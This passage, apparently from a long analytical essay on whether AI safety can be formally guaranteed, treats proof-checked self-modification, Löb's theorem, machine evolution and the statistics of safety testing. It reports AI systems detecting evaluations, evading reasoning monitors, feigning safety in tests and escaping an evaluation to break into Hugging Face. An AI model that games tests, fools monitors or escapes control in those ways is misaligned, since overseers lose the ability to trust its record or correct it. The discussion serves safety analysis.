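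Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that the finiteness of machines doesn't solve the problem even in theory. Exhaustive search can check any single finite system, though it may take impossibly long. But Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the statements that hold in every finite structure, so no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety rule holds on all possible finite hardware. A developer who knows which computers the plant will use doesn't need such a general algorithm. Gumbau Mezquita replies that a general AI system will change itself, so the developer doesn't know which system will be running next.

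### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita describes self-modification as a rule that turns each version of a program into the next. The proof makes three assumptions about the rule. First, what the new version computes depends only on what the old version computes, not on how the old version's code is written. Second, a program that never answers anything counts as unsafe, and the rule leaves it unsafe. Third, the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe.

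Under these assumptions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the change preserves its safety status. This again follows from Rice's theorem, because preserving that status is a property of what a program computes, and only some programs have it. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting safety certificate.

That conclusion goes further than the theorem. In the example Gumbau Mezquita uses to show that such rules exist, a program counts as safe if it answers every question, and the change makes it answer only question 0. If we know that the present version is safe, we know that the next one won't be. But no algorithm can determine whether the present version is safe, so the difficulty in this example isn't specific to change.

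Under other rules for producing new versions, the safety of future versions is undecidable. Suppose a version is safe if it answers question 1 correctly, and each new version answers question 1 the way the old one answered question 2. Then no algorithm can determine in every case whether the next version will be safe, even if the present one is known to be. But this again rules out only a method that works for all programs, and the developer needs one that works for a single program.

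A system could be restricted to changes it has proved safe. It could propose any new version, but it would have to supply a proof that the new version obeys the specification. A fixed program would check each proof in finite time, and the old version would keep running until the checker accepted the proof. If the first version is safe and the checker accepts only proofs of true statements, every later version is safe too.

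Gumbau Mezquita's theorem doesn't bar this system, because none of its changes turns a safe version into an unsafe one. The paper acknowledges this for systems limited to a fixed set of permitted changes, but says they give up some ability to improve themselves. It says requiring proofs is less certain to work, because there is no general guarantee that each new certification will be correct. But a proof checker only has to check whether each line of a given proof follows from the lines before it. The objection would be fair against a procedure with the harder task of judging every program it received.

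The system can also keep changing. The warehouse planner could find better routes every week while the filter stayed the same, and the proof about braking would cover every new planner in advance.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that one AI system can't solve the problem by supervising another, because a supervisor able to understand a general AI must itself be general and would need its own supervisor. This argument doesn't apply to the proof checker either, since the checker doesn't have to understand the system that wrote the proof.

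The system must then give up every improvement for which it finds no proof, including many safe ones. If the world model leaves out the toxic vapour, each new version can release the vapour even though its proof is correct.

### The Löbian obstacle

The developer argues from outside the system that every version stays safe, assuming that the checker accepts only proofs of true statements. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) examines what happens when the system has to make such an argument itself. It calls agents "tiling" if each one approves of building a very similar successor, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

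Suppose a system acts only when it can prove, in some formal system of logic T, that the action is safe. It is thinking of building a successor that follows the same rule, also using T. If the successor is cleverer, the parent can't work out everything it will do. So the parent needs a general argument:

1. The successor does only what T proves to be safe.
2. Whatever T proves to be safe is safe.
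3. So whatever the successor does is safe.

The parent has to prove the second line in T, but it can't because of a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955. For any statement S, T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only if it can already prove S.

Löb's theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's result that no consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose T, a system of that strength, proves "if T proves S, then S" for some statement S. Adding the assumption that S is false gives a larger system, which can prove that T doesn't prove S. But if T doesn't prove S, then adding "S is false" to T causes no contradiction, so the larger system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it must be inconsistent. That means T contradicts "S is false", so T proves S.

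Let S be "opening valve 7 is safe". The parent can prove that T is trustworthy about S only if it can prove S directly. It can't do that in advance for every valve and every situation the successor will meet, which is why it needed a general argument.

The parent would have to reject the successor under its own rule even if both were perfectly safe. A developer who loosened the rule to avoid this might loosen it too much.

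One partial solution is to give the successor a weaker logic. The parent, which reasons in T, can prove that some weaker logics are trustworthy, so it can approve a successor that uses one of them. But that successor must give its own successor a still weaker logic, and after enough generations the logic may be too weak for running a factory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this decline, but they consider the underlying puzzle only partly solved.

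The developer can also let the system replace its planner but never its proof checker. The system then doesn't have to prove that the checker is trustworthy, because people have already decided to trust it. When the system builds a new factory, it can install an exact copy of the checker, and an algorithm can verify the copy by comparing the text of the two programs. The system can't upgrade to a better logic without human approval, but this seems a small sacrifice, since ordinary mathematics is already strong enough for proofs about brakes and pumps.

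A third approach is to have the system weigh probabilities instead of looking for proofs. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves some first results for such agents. The paper's agents follow updateless decision theory, which means they do what they would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation they would face.

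Suppose a robot could rewire itself with a soldering iron so that it behaves differently tomorrow. It could instead pretend to do so and then behave in the new way anyway. If the results depend only on what the robot visibly does, both plans are equally good, so the robot never has a positive reason to rewire itself. This argument is essentially the whole proof for an agent that chooses all its future behaviour at once.

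As Demski and colleagues point out, no powerful agent could plan its whole future in a single calculation. An agent that makes one decision at a time can get stuck with a worse outcome. In their example, an agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and chooses again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it believes it probably pressed red the first time, it will press red the second time. Such an agent might want to rewire itself to coordinate its decisions better.

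To prove that this agent won't want to rewire itself, Demski and colleagues have to assume that it has no such coordination problems, which they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption". They present all these results as sketches. The results also concern only what an agent has reason to do. A damaged chip or a hacker can still change a robot that has no reason to rewire itself, and if the robot's values were bad to begin with, under the theorem it has no reason to improve them.

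### Yampolskiy's perpetual safety machine

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks that all such efforts must eventually fail. In an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break his argument down into its premises. He argues that guaranteeing safety forever would mean writing the most complex software in history without bugs and keeping it that way for a hundred years or more, while the system learns and modifies itself and malicious people interfere with it. Formal verification can approach certainty but never reach it, and humanity could not try again if it went extinct.

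Rice's theorem rules out a checker that can judge the safety of every AI system, but it does not rule out a proof that a particular system is safe. Comparing a safe AI system to a perpetual motion machine is therefore too strong, because no known law makes safe AI impossible. An engineer can reject a new design for a perpetual motion machine without looking at it, since the laws of thermodynamics rule out all such machines.

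The premise about bugs also sets a higher standard than a guarantee requires. The regulator wants to know that certain harms won't happen, and the warehouse planner could be full of bugs without causing a collision. Koçak and colleagues inferred a premise that Yampolskiy left unstated, that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. That is a good reason to doubt a developer who promises perfection, but it only describes what human programmers have done so far. A guarantee can also state a probability of safety below 100%. The lack of a second attempt is a reason to make the probability of harm very small, but it doesn't show whether anyone can.

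Another of Yampolskiy's premises, that a self-modifying system can store parts of its code outside itself, is harder to answer. Suppose the factory's system sends a supplier a useful scheduling program that also controls the supplier's robots, which have no filter. Those robots could kill people even though every proof about the factory's own machines would still be correct.

Requiring a proof for every program that leaves the factory would not cover everything the system could send out. It could also send out a machine design or instructions for a person to follow, and the effects of either depend on the outside world. Even a system that hides nothing could build machines that copy themselves and change in ways that neither it nor the developer chose, and a checker that examines proposed changes would not detect these unplanned ones.

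## Whether self-sustaining machines would evolve away from human needs

An unplanned change in a machine matters most when it helps that machine multiply. Suppose the factories use two designs of repair robot, and one lasts longer because its joints leak a little toxic oil, which keeps the grit out. Robots of that design finish more repairs, so the factories that use them run for more hours and build more of them. After a few decades most repair robots leak, and the oil has poisoned the soil, though that was never a goal of the system or of anyone else. This is natural selection, which happens wherever things differ, their copies inherit the differences, and some differences lead to more copies.

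Substrate-needs convergence is the philosopher Forrest Landry's claim that selection of this kind would lead self-sustaining machinery to kill all organic life. (A "substrate" is the material something is made of.) According to Roman Yen's *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a summary of one of Landry's dialogues, any attempt to use artificial general intelligence would eventually end all carbon-based life. Remmelt Ellen, who works with Landry, has defended the argument in several essays. Will Petillo's *Substrate Needs Convergence* (2024) limits it to AI systems that form a complete, self-sufficient machine ecosystem. This version would apply to the self-sufficient AI population that Cotra describes, but not to a chatbot or a single robot. If the argument is right, no developer could honestly guarantee the safety of such a population.

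### The nine steps

Petillo's *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* breaks the argument into nine steps. In shortened form:

1. No system can fully sense, model or control its surroundings.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself therefore has effects that even a superintelligent system can't foresee.
3. Because of such effects, some parts will start to promote their own growth more than the system intended.
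4. Selection favours these parts over parts that serve the system's original goals.
5. Preventing this would take more control than any system can have.
6. Over time, parts that serve their own growth replace the others.
7. Machines and organic life need incompatible physical conditions.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over organic life.
9. The machines therefore eventually destroy all organic life, whatever goals they began with.

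Petillo doesn't commit himself on whether the argument is true. He aims only to show that it is plausible.

The limits on sensing and foresight are well established, since sensors are noisy and every model leaves something out. How much these errors matter depends on whether they cancel out. Petillo contrasts the pressure of a gas in a container, which we can predict because the random movements of its molecules average out, with the paths of three bodies orbiting each other, which we can't predict for long because even the smallest error in their starting positions keeps growing. A world run by machines would surely contain processes of both kinds.

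Some parts could also plausibly start to promote their own growth. Petillo compares this to cancer. The immune system destroys most cells that begin to multiply out of control, but some escape and kill the body. Ellen compares it to *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite that makes rats lose their fear of the smell of cats, which helps it reach its next host. The rat's far greater intelligence doesn't protect it. Ellen adds that machine parts could be harder to suppress than a parasite, because a part that spreads might also help the machinery around it grow.

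The claim that selection would favour such parts is ordinary evolutionary theory, provided that copies inherit the difference. A lot depends on that condition.

### Selection without a plan

Landry and Ellen's argument doesn't require any part of the machinery to want anything, unlike Omohundro's example of a chess robot that resists being switched off because staying on helps it win. Ellen compares the process to the evolution of feathers. Small dinosaurs had hair-like growths that eventually became useful for flying, but no dinosaur was trying to fly. In a discussion of Ellen's *The Control Problem*, a critic objected that machines would have the rest of the solar system to work with. Ellen replied that the argument is about physical effects that the machines usually don't track, not about how they plan where to build.

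So a proof that the system had good goals would answer Omohundro's argument but not Ellen's. But selection is weaker than planning in some ways. It can't favour a change for benefits that arrive only later, whereas a planner can accept a century of losses to get them. Selection also doesn't favour a part for benefits that its rivals share equally. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) explains this for helpful behaviour. If one family of AI systems makes people richer, and people then build more AI of every kind, the helpful family has used its own resources to produce a benefit that all its competitors receive.

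The conditions machines need give little reason to think that selection would push them to make the planet unlivable. Ellen points out that making chips requires melting silicon at over 1,400°C, which would burn our bodies, and that chips run best at temperatures that would freeze us. But only the furnace has to be that hot, and people already live near chip factories. Ellen also notes that hardware tolerates a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than we do, which means machines could survive without our conditions but doesn't show that they need different ones.

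Some machines would benefit from changes to the environment. Many would last longer, for example, with less oxygen and moisture, which corrode metal. But a machine that spent energy removing oxygen from the air would help every other machine as much as itself, so selection would favour machines that left the work to others.

Selection does favour growth that takes few resources, and such growth can produce heat and poison as by-products. A large enough industry could therefore ruin the biosphere even if its machines worked well in our climate, which makes the incompatibility plausible for a simpler reason than the one Ellen gives. Petillo adds that people, unlike self-sufficient machines, depend on the living world and so have a reason to stop before this happens.

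Machines could plausibly also have a competitive advantage. They can swap broken parts, and they can copy what they have learned within seconds, while a person takes about two decades to grow up. But living things heal themselves and grow from food at room temperature, which no robot can do yet.

### A variant that grows faster

A small model shows how quickly selection could work. Suppose one machine in a million belongs to a variant whose numbers grow by 20% a year, while the rest grow by 10%. Each year the ratio of variants to other machines is multiplied by 1.2/1.1, or about 1.09. The two groups are equal after n years, where

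(1.2/1.1)ⁿ = 1,000,000

This gives a value for n of about 159. The variant makes up only 0.6% of all machines after a century, but half after about 160 years and 99% about 50 years later.

The variant's starting share matters much less than the size of its advantage. If it began as one machine in a billion instead of one in a million, it would need only about 80 more years to catch up. If it started at one in a million but gained 1% a year on the others instead of 9%, it would take about 1,400 years. Landry estimates that selection among self-sustaining machines would cause extinction across the ecosystem in less than 500 years. To catch up from one in a million in that time, a variant would need an advantage of about 2.8% a year.

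At 10% growth, even the ordinary machines would increase nearly four-million-fold in 159 years, which Earth couldn't support. But the variant would take over just as quickly if the total number of machines stayed constant and it kept its relative advantage, because the calculation depends only on the ratio between the two groups.

If every copy is exact and there is no variant at the start, none ever appears. But copies don't have to be exact if something removes the variants. Suppose inspectors find and scrap a fraction d of the variant machines each year. The variant now grows by a factor of 1.2 × (1 − d), so it gains on the others only if d is less than one in twelve. Catching just one variant machine in ten each year would therefore make the variant's share shrink. If copying errors create one new variant machine per million machines each year and inspectors catch half of all variants,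 the variant's share stays at about two in a million indefinitely.

That is far less than complete control, but inspectors remove only what they recognise. Suppose one variant machine in a thousand looks normal in every inspection and passes this trait on to its copies. This hidden type starts at one in a billion and reaches half of all machines after about 240 years, so the inspections delay the takeover by only 80 years. Ellen argues that error correction likewise removes the unsafe variants it can detect and leaves the undetectable ones to spread.

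The argument therefore holds only if some variant grows faster, passes on its advantage and evades every inspection the system ever devises. A variant also gets harder to hide as it spreads. Inspectors who see nothing wrong with a robot may still find oil in the soil if they think to look there.

### Code and hardware

Exact copying is realistic for code. A computer can calculate a 256-bit fingerprint of a program, and a random change would leave a good fingerprint unchanged only about once in 10⁷⁷ cases. If a billion machines checked their software every second for a billion years, they would make about 3 × 10²⁵ checks. They would therefore almost certainly detect all random damage, and a machine could replace a damaged program with a good copy.

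A gearbox has no such fingerprint, and no two gearboxes are identical. But robots usually wouldn't inherit these differences. A robot with a crooked arm builds the next robot from a stored drawing, so the new arm is straight. Hardware can be nearly as stable as code if the drawings stay fixed and the measuring instruments stay accurate. A factory that calibrates each new gauge against an old one can pass errors on, so it would have to compare its gauges regularly with something that doesn't change, such as the wavelength of a particular kind of light.

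Machines inherit changes to their design. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) gives the example of an automated repair to a chip's circuit design. The repaired design passes its functional tests, but the repair has weakened a rule about which parts of the system may access what. Later designs reuse the faulty module and inherit the weakness. Error correction would copy the flaw exactly, because it protects a file against random damage, not against a bad change that the system has accepted.

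Software that keeps learning is harder still, because it is supposed to change. Ellen grants that error correction works for individual bits and that backups work well in aircraft, whose software isn't constantly changing. He doubts they would work for a large neural network, let alone an entire automated economy.

The reassuring version of the model fits fixed programs and machines built from fixed drawings, while the worrying version fits machinery that learns or redesigns itself. The developer could fix much of the system in advance, including the small filters and proof checkers that limit what the machines do. But a self-sufficient system would eventually have to adapt to changes such as a mineral running out, and it couldn't do that if its factory designs never changed.

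### The case for stable goals

In *AGI and Lock-In*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman reach almost the opposite conclusion to Landry's. They argue that advanced AI could let an institution keep the same values for millions or even billions of years. AI would let the institution store complicated values digitally. Error correction would keep them intact, and copies in many places would survive local disasters. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate intelligent action could then interrupt the stability.

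In today's neural networks, the same billions of numbers hold both what a model knows and what it tends to pursue, and nobody has identified a separate part that holds only its goals. Keeping those goals fixed would be easiest if they were stored separately, where learning couldn't change them. A system could instead keep an unaltered copy of its first version to judge later ones, although the copy might not understand them. The essay also discusses the extreme measure of preventing all reasoning that could plausibly change the system's values, which would halt progress in philosophy.

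The case that digital systems can preserve their stored values without drift is convincing, but Landry's argument is about what machines do. A rule about protecting rivers could survive in a file for a billion years while pumps drained every river, if the system's measurements missed the damage. Exact storage also preserves mistakes. If the first version's values left out insects, every later version's values would too.

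### Defences, restraint and distance

A commenter on Petillo's essay suggests that a superintelligent system could build 100 layers of defence against unwanted variants and replace any layer that failed. But if the same system designed every layer from the same world model, the layers would probably share blind spots, just as thick smoke can blind both a camera and a laser scanner.

Landry gives the example of Boeing. In 2024 a panel came off one of its airliners in flight, although the company and its regulator both had procedures that should have prevented this. Two fatal crashes of the same family of aircraft had already led to more caution. The example supports both sides. Small oversights can slip through many checks, but flying is also very safe overall, largely because investigators study each failure and engineers fix its cause, which requires that somebody survive the failure to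 do this work.

Petillo replies more generally that a more intelligent system has more parts, and that its complexity grows faster than its ability to control them. He concedes that this rests on complicated mathematics he can't present. This pattern doesn't hold for everything that grows. Elephants, for example, have many times more cells than people but don't die of cancer more often, partly because they have extra copies of a gene that suppresses tumours.

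The reader also suggests that the system could stop making itself more complex. Petillo answers that a less cautious rival would then overtake it. Such competition is a serious problem for any guarantee, but it doesn't show that a single system without rivals must lose control of its own parts.

Another critic asked Ellen why there are still cattle in India. If powerful species always end up using whatever would help them grow, people there should have eaten the cows long ago, but the Hindu majority has never accepted this. Ellen replied that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, which is short in evolutionary terms, and that cows need almost the same environment as people. People in India also milk cows and slaughter or export some of them. The custom may also have an economic reason, since a family without land can let its cow graze on other people's. Ellen's reply about time is weak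 because 4,000 years is eight times as long as Landry thinks extinction would take. But Ellen also argues that nearly every machine would have to show restraint, and the selection model supports this. If one machine in a million lacks restraint and nothing stops it, its descendants eventually take over, so restraint would need enforcement to last.

A system that cared about people might also foresee this and shut itself down. Petillo thinks that could work while the system is still in a laboratory. Once its parts had spread around the world, a shutdown might make things worse, because the parts hardest to switch off would survive and multiply.

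The machines could also help humanity for a while and then leave for a distant galaxy. Distance would make accidents much less dangerous, since waste from a factory near Jupiter wouldn't reach Earth's rivers. But Petillo replies that keeping machines and living things apart would take constant vigilance. A large population of machines in space might eventually produce some that returned, if Earth had anything they could use.

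### The missing proof

The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that no system can have enough control to stop these variants. When a reader asked for the proof, Ellen replied at length that the argument is unfamiliar and takes patience to understand, but didn't supply one. *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, a project proposal from Ellen's group, acknowledges that nobody had proved the claim in mathematical notation from empirically sound premises.

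The project hoped to start with a toy model. Anders Sandberg, one of the collaborators, describes it in the proposal as a study of functions that take bits as input and produce bits as output. The functions vary in complexity and in "hashiness", or how thoroughly they mix information. One function represents the AI and another represents the system that keeps it aligned. The mathematicians would look for limits on how well the second function can keep the first producing the desired output. A theorem about these functions would not show whether real factories behave like them.

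Ellen argues informally that a control system can detect and correct only a small part of the machinery's effects, while selection acts on all of them. This is true, but it doesn't follow that control must fail. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without tracking individual air molecules, because it needs to control only their average energy. Control fails in the way Ellen describes only if some of the effects that escape it both spread and do harm. Ellen thinks critics must show that selection is simple enough to control. The developer must show this, having offered a guarantee, but Landry's claim that extinction is certain needs its own proof.

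Lo and Zhao have a formal model of part of the problem. In their model, families of AI systems compete to multiply. Each copy either spends a fraction c of its resources on helping people or uses everything to make more copies. In each generation there is a probability p that a shock, such as a failure of shared hardware, hits a whole family. People then restore the copies that helped them, so helpfulness works like insurance. If people always recognise the helpful copies and offer no other reward, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is

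f = p/c − (1 − p) × h

where h is the machines' ability to restore themselves, divided by people's ability to restore them. (If the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1, the share is 0 or 1.) Suppose p is 2% and c is 5%. Then f is 40% if the machines can't restore themselves at all, and about 20% if h is 0.2. It falls to zero when h reaches about 0.41, so helpful behaviour disappears before the machines can restore themselves even half as well as people can.

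People could prevent this by giving helpful copies enough extra resources in normal times to make up for what they lose by helping, but people would need to have something that self-sufficient machines could still use. Lo and Zhao also find that when restrictions on which systems may operate produce helpful behaviour, that behaviour can erode once the restrictions end. If people can't judge behaviour accurately, severe penalties may favour systems that only appear helpful.

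These results make it more plausible that selection would work against people once machines no longer needed them. But the model assumes that copies inherit their behaviour and that unhelpful behaviour harms people. It also contains no superintelligent system trying to control its own parts, so it doesn't test whether one could.

Researchers could test this on a small scale by letting thousands of learning programs copy themselves in a sealed simulation, with an inspector program that removes variants that start to spread, and then repeatedly doubling the number of programs. If the inspector needed an ever larger share of the total computing power, that would support Petillo's claim that complexity outpaces control. If the share levelled off, suppression would look feasible, at least for software. The experiment would provide little evidence about variants that take centuries to appear, or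 about harm that the inspector cannot measure.

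## What testing can show, and how small the risk must be

A simulated population of programs can run for months but not for centuries, and every other test has a similar limit. Without a proof that covers the vapour, the aquifer and the slow spread of leaky robots, the developer would have to rely on tests for much of the guarantee. One failure is enough to show that a machine is dangerous, but it is harder to judge how safe a machine is from a record without failures.

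### The rule of three

Suppose a machine has the same small probability p of failing in every trial, whatever happened in earlier trials. It gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−np). If p were large, a clean record would take a lot of luck. For 95% confidence, we look for the value of p at which that luck would have a probability of only 5%:

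e^(−np) = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives np = ln 20, or about 3. So after n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the probability of failure is at most about 3/n per trial.

The self-driving car that covered a million miles without help therefore supports an upper limit of about three failures per million miles. We can be only about 63% confident that it fails less than once per million miles.

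A small sample can be enough to answer a modest question. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers on AI alignment and found that none cited an independent check of its main claim. The rule gives an upper limit of 30% for the share of alignment papers that cite such a check, and Navaie's slightly different method gives 27.8%. If the ten papers were typical, independent checks aren't common in the field.

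The rule can also help test the assumptions behind a proof. The warehouse guarantee assumed that the robot's sensor misses someone in at most one shift in a million. To show this, the company would need three million shifts without a miss. With 1,000 robots working three shifts a day, that would take 1,000 days, which is slow but possible.

Aviation's target is much stricter, at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would still need 340 years. Such a strict target is reasonable. According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), a system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years,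 and each aircraft has many critical systems.

### Why debugging doesn't close the gap

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), written for NASA, examines several possible ways around this problem. It considers a system that may fail in at most one in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, the expected wait for one failure is 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

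One idea is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program that Butler and Finelli studied, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over the first six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. (That this matches the earlier figure is a coincidence.)

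Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down so much because the bugs that cause the most failures show up first. Each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new bug, possibly worse than the old one, so strictly speaking the tester has to start counting again.

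Three teams could also write the same program separately, with the machine following the majority of the three outputs. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs, and the program runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that if the versions tend to fail together, the system could fail as often as once in 100 hours. In the best-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. An input that confuses one programmer often confuses others. Showing that shared failures are rare enough takes as much testing as checking the whole system directly.

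Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a program receives one input a day, and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, about 1.3 years of testing could show that it meets the same target. Some decisions in a steel plant, such as how much ore to order, are that infrequent. But the real consequences of an order take longer than a tenth of a second to appear, so these tests would have to use a simulation, and their results would be only as reliable as its world model.

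How much the regulator learns from a test also depends on what it already believed. Littlewood and Strigini show that, for an observer with no earlier opinion, a program that has run for t hours without failing has a 50% chance of failing in the next t hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, its chance of running another million without failing is about 0.1%. An observer who expects a million failure-free hours after testing for only 1,000 must have more or less expected them before the test.

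A little of that expectation could come from the developer's track record. If ten earlier products built with the same design method all met the target, the same kind of reasoning gives the next one an 11/12 probability of meeting it. The expectation could also come from a proof. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give nearly complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet. The braking filter and the verified kernel look like good candidates now.

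Aircraft software may still be safe. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one useful case, though probably not in all. Some complex products have proved extremely reliable, but their makers learned this from years of use by many customers. The developer can't wait for such evidence, because the regulator wants it before anyone switches the system on.

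### Testing something that may notice the test

These calculations all assume that the tests resemble real use. Volkswagen deliberately broke this assumption with software in its diesel cars that detected the conditions of an official emissions test and ran the engine more cleanly than on the road. More tests of the same type would have given the same wrong result.

An AI system might do this without being programmed to. According to excerpts that Zvi published in November 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a report on the model's abilities and risks, described more signs that the model could detect when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This doesn't show that the model behaves worse outside tests, since it could detect a test and still behave as usual. But it makes good test results weaker evidence than they would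 be for a lift or a gearbox, which can't detect a test.

Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 1% chance that a system is only pretending to be safe. Such a system would behave well in any test it recognised. If it recognised every test, it would score as perfectly as a safe system, so after a million tests the chance would still be 1%. If it failed to recognise one test in 1,000 and misbehaved in that one, the rule of three would apply again, and 3,000 tests would have a 95% chance of exposing it.

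Disguised tests are therefore very useful. A developer could copy real office tasks so closely that a system couldn't tell the difference, but faking control of a thousand factories would be much harder. A system that behaved well whenever it was unsure whether it was being tested could wait until it held more power than any responsible developer would grant for a test.

Tests of capable systems can themselves cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gardels also discusses this episode in *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*.

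The system being tested is also weaker than the one that will run the factories. After deployment it will have more robots, more copies of itself and more experience, and better versions may replace it. If it changes every week, no version will have a clean safety record longer than a week.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Max Tegmark and several students, tries to predict how well oversight works when the overseer is weaker than the system it oversees. AI models played games in which one side tried to deceive and the other tried to detect the deception, for example by finding a hidden flaw in a program. The paper measures strength in Elo points, the rating system used in chess. With a gap of 400 points, the stronger player should win about ten games in eleven. The paper then estimates how likely oversight is to succeed when weak overseers supervise slightly stronger ones,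 which supervise stronger ones still.

When the deceiver's general capability was 400 points higher than the first overseer's, the estimated success rate of the best chain of overseers ranged from 9.4% in a war game to 51.7% in a debate, where a judge picking the winner at random would be right half the time. These are simplified games with models instructed to deceive, so we can infer little about a real factory from the percentages. But they don't support the hope that people could test a superintelligent system just by having slightly weaker AI watch it.

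Nobody can learn from a failure that kills everyone, and we would learn little from early success. Building one superintelligent system and surviving its first year would count as one trial without a failure. The shortcut 3/n doesn't work for a single trial, so we need the exact formula, 1 − p = 0.05, where p is the risk per year. It gives an upper limit of 95% on that risk, at 95% confidence.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, concludes that developers are trying to make the wrong kind of system safe. In *AI* (2024), a talk on what happens if the field succeeds, he imagines an aviation industry that breeds ever larger birds to carry passengers. The regulator refuses to certify them because in every test the birds eat the passengers or drop them in the sea, and the breeders complain that the rules are too strict. Russell wants AI systems whose safety follows from how they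 are built, so that nobody needs to test them. Eliminating testing goes too far, since someone must measure the brakes of even a perfectly understood robot. But tests of brakes are much more informative than tests of character, because brakes can't detect a test and change how they perform.

### How small a risk would be acceptable

How much evidence the regulator needs depends on how much risk people should accept. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Russell uses nuclear power as a comparison. He argues that if one meltdown in ten million years is acceptable, the limit for human extinction should be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Koch's account of his views, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, puts the acceptable risk of a meltdown at one in a million a year and the limit for extinction at one in 100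 million.

Actual nuclear rules are looser. The US regulator's benchmark for core damage is a one in 10,000 chance per reactor per year, though most such accidents would release little radiation. Russell's comparison still makes sense as a statement of priorities, because extinction is vastly worse than a meltdown.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per ten million flights, and suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk from AI that could threaten humanity. The paper doesn't say what would count as a flight for AI. If it is the launch of a new model, there might be a few hundred flights in a decade. If it is an hour of operation, there would soon be ten million flights, enough to expect about one serious accident even at the limit.

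| What the figure describes | Probability |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic failure of an aircraft system, target | 1 in a billion per hour |
| Serious accident, commercial aviation | about 1 in 10 million per flight |
| Core damage, US nuclear benchmark | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |
| Human extinction from AI, Russell's limit | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |
| Human extinction from AI, Hubinger's estimate | more than 10% within a decade |

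A risk of one in a billion per hour comes to about one in 114,000 over a year of continuous running, so it is less strict than it looks beside the figures in the table. If the failure killed all eight billion people, this yearly risk would mean an average of 70,000 deaths a year. Navaie uses aviation's figure only as an analogy, because nobody has accident statistics for AI or a complete list of the ways it could fail.

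If Russell's limits are yearly, as his nuclear comparison suggests, they amount to an average of 8 to 80 deaths a year. That seems a reasonable order of magnitude for a technology with large benefits, but this average leaves out other species and the people who would never be born.

Researchers' estimates are far above these limits. Hubinger gave his figure in September 2026 and, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, also said Anthropic was "trying its best". Spread evenly over the decade, 10% is about 1% a year, a million times Russell's looser limit. Russell's interview also lists estimates from the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of catastrophic harm at 25%, Sundar Pichai of Google at 10% and Elon Musk at 20%.

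These are opinions rather than measurements, and they vary enormously. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* contrasts two pioneers of deep learning: Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks loss of control is the default outcome, and Yann LeCun, who thinks its probability is negligible. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, objects that risk is normally the product of a hazard, what is exposed to it and how vulnerable that is, and that "AI" is too vague to be a hazard. This is a good objection to treating 10% as if it came from an engineering model. The regulator can't work out from that number which factory or compound to worry about.

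But a risk that can only be estimated vaguely may still be large. Price answers a similar objection by saying that decision makers often have only experts' rough judgements. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed afterwards estimated about one in 100. The shuttle failed catastrophically on 2 of its 135 flights, so the engineers' rough judgement was much closer.

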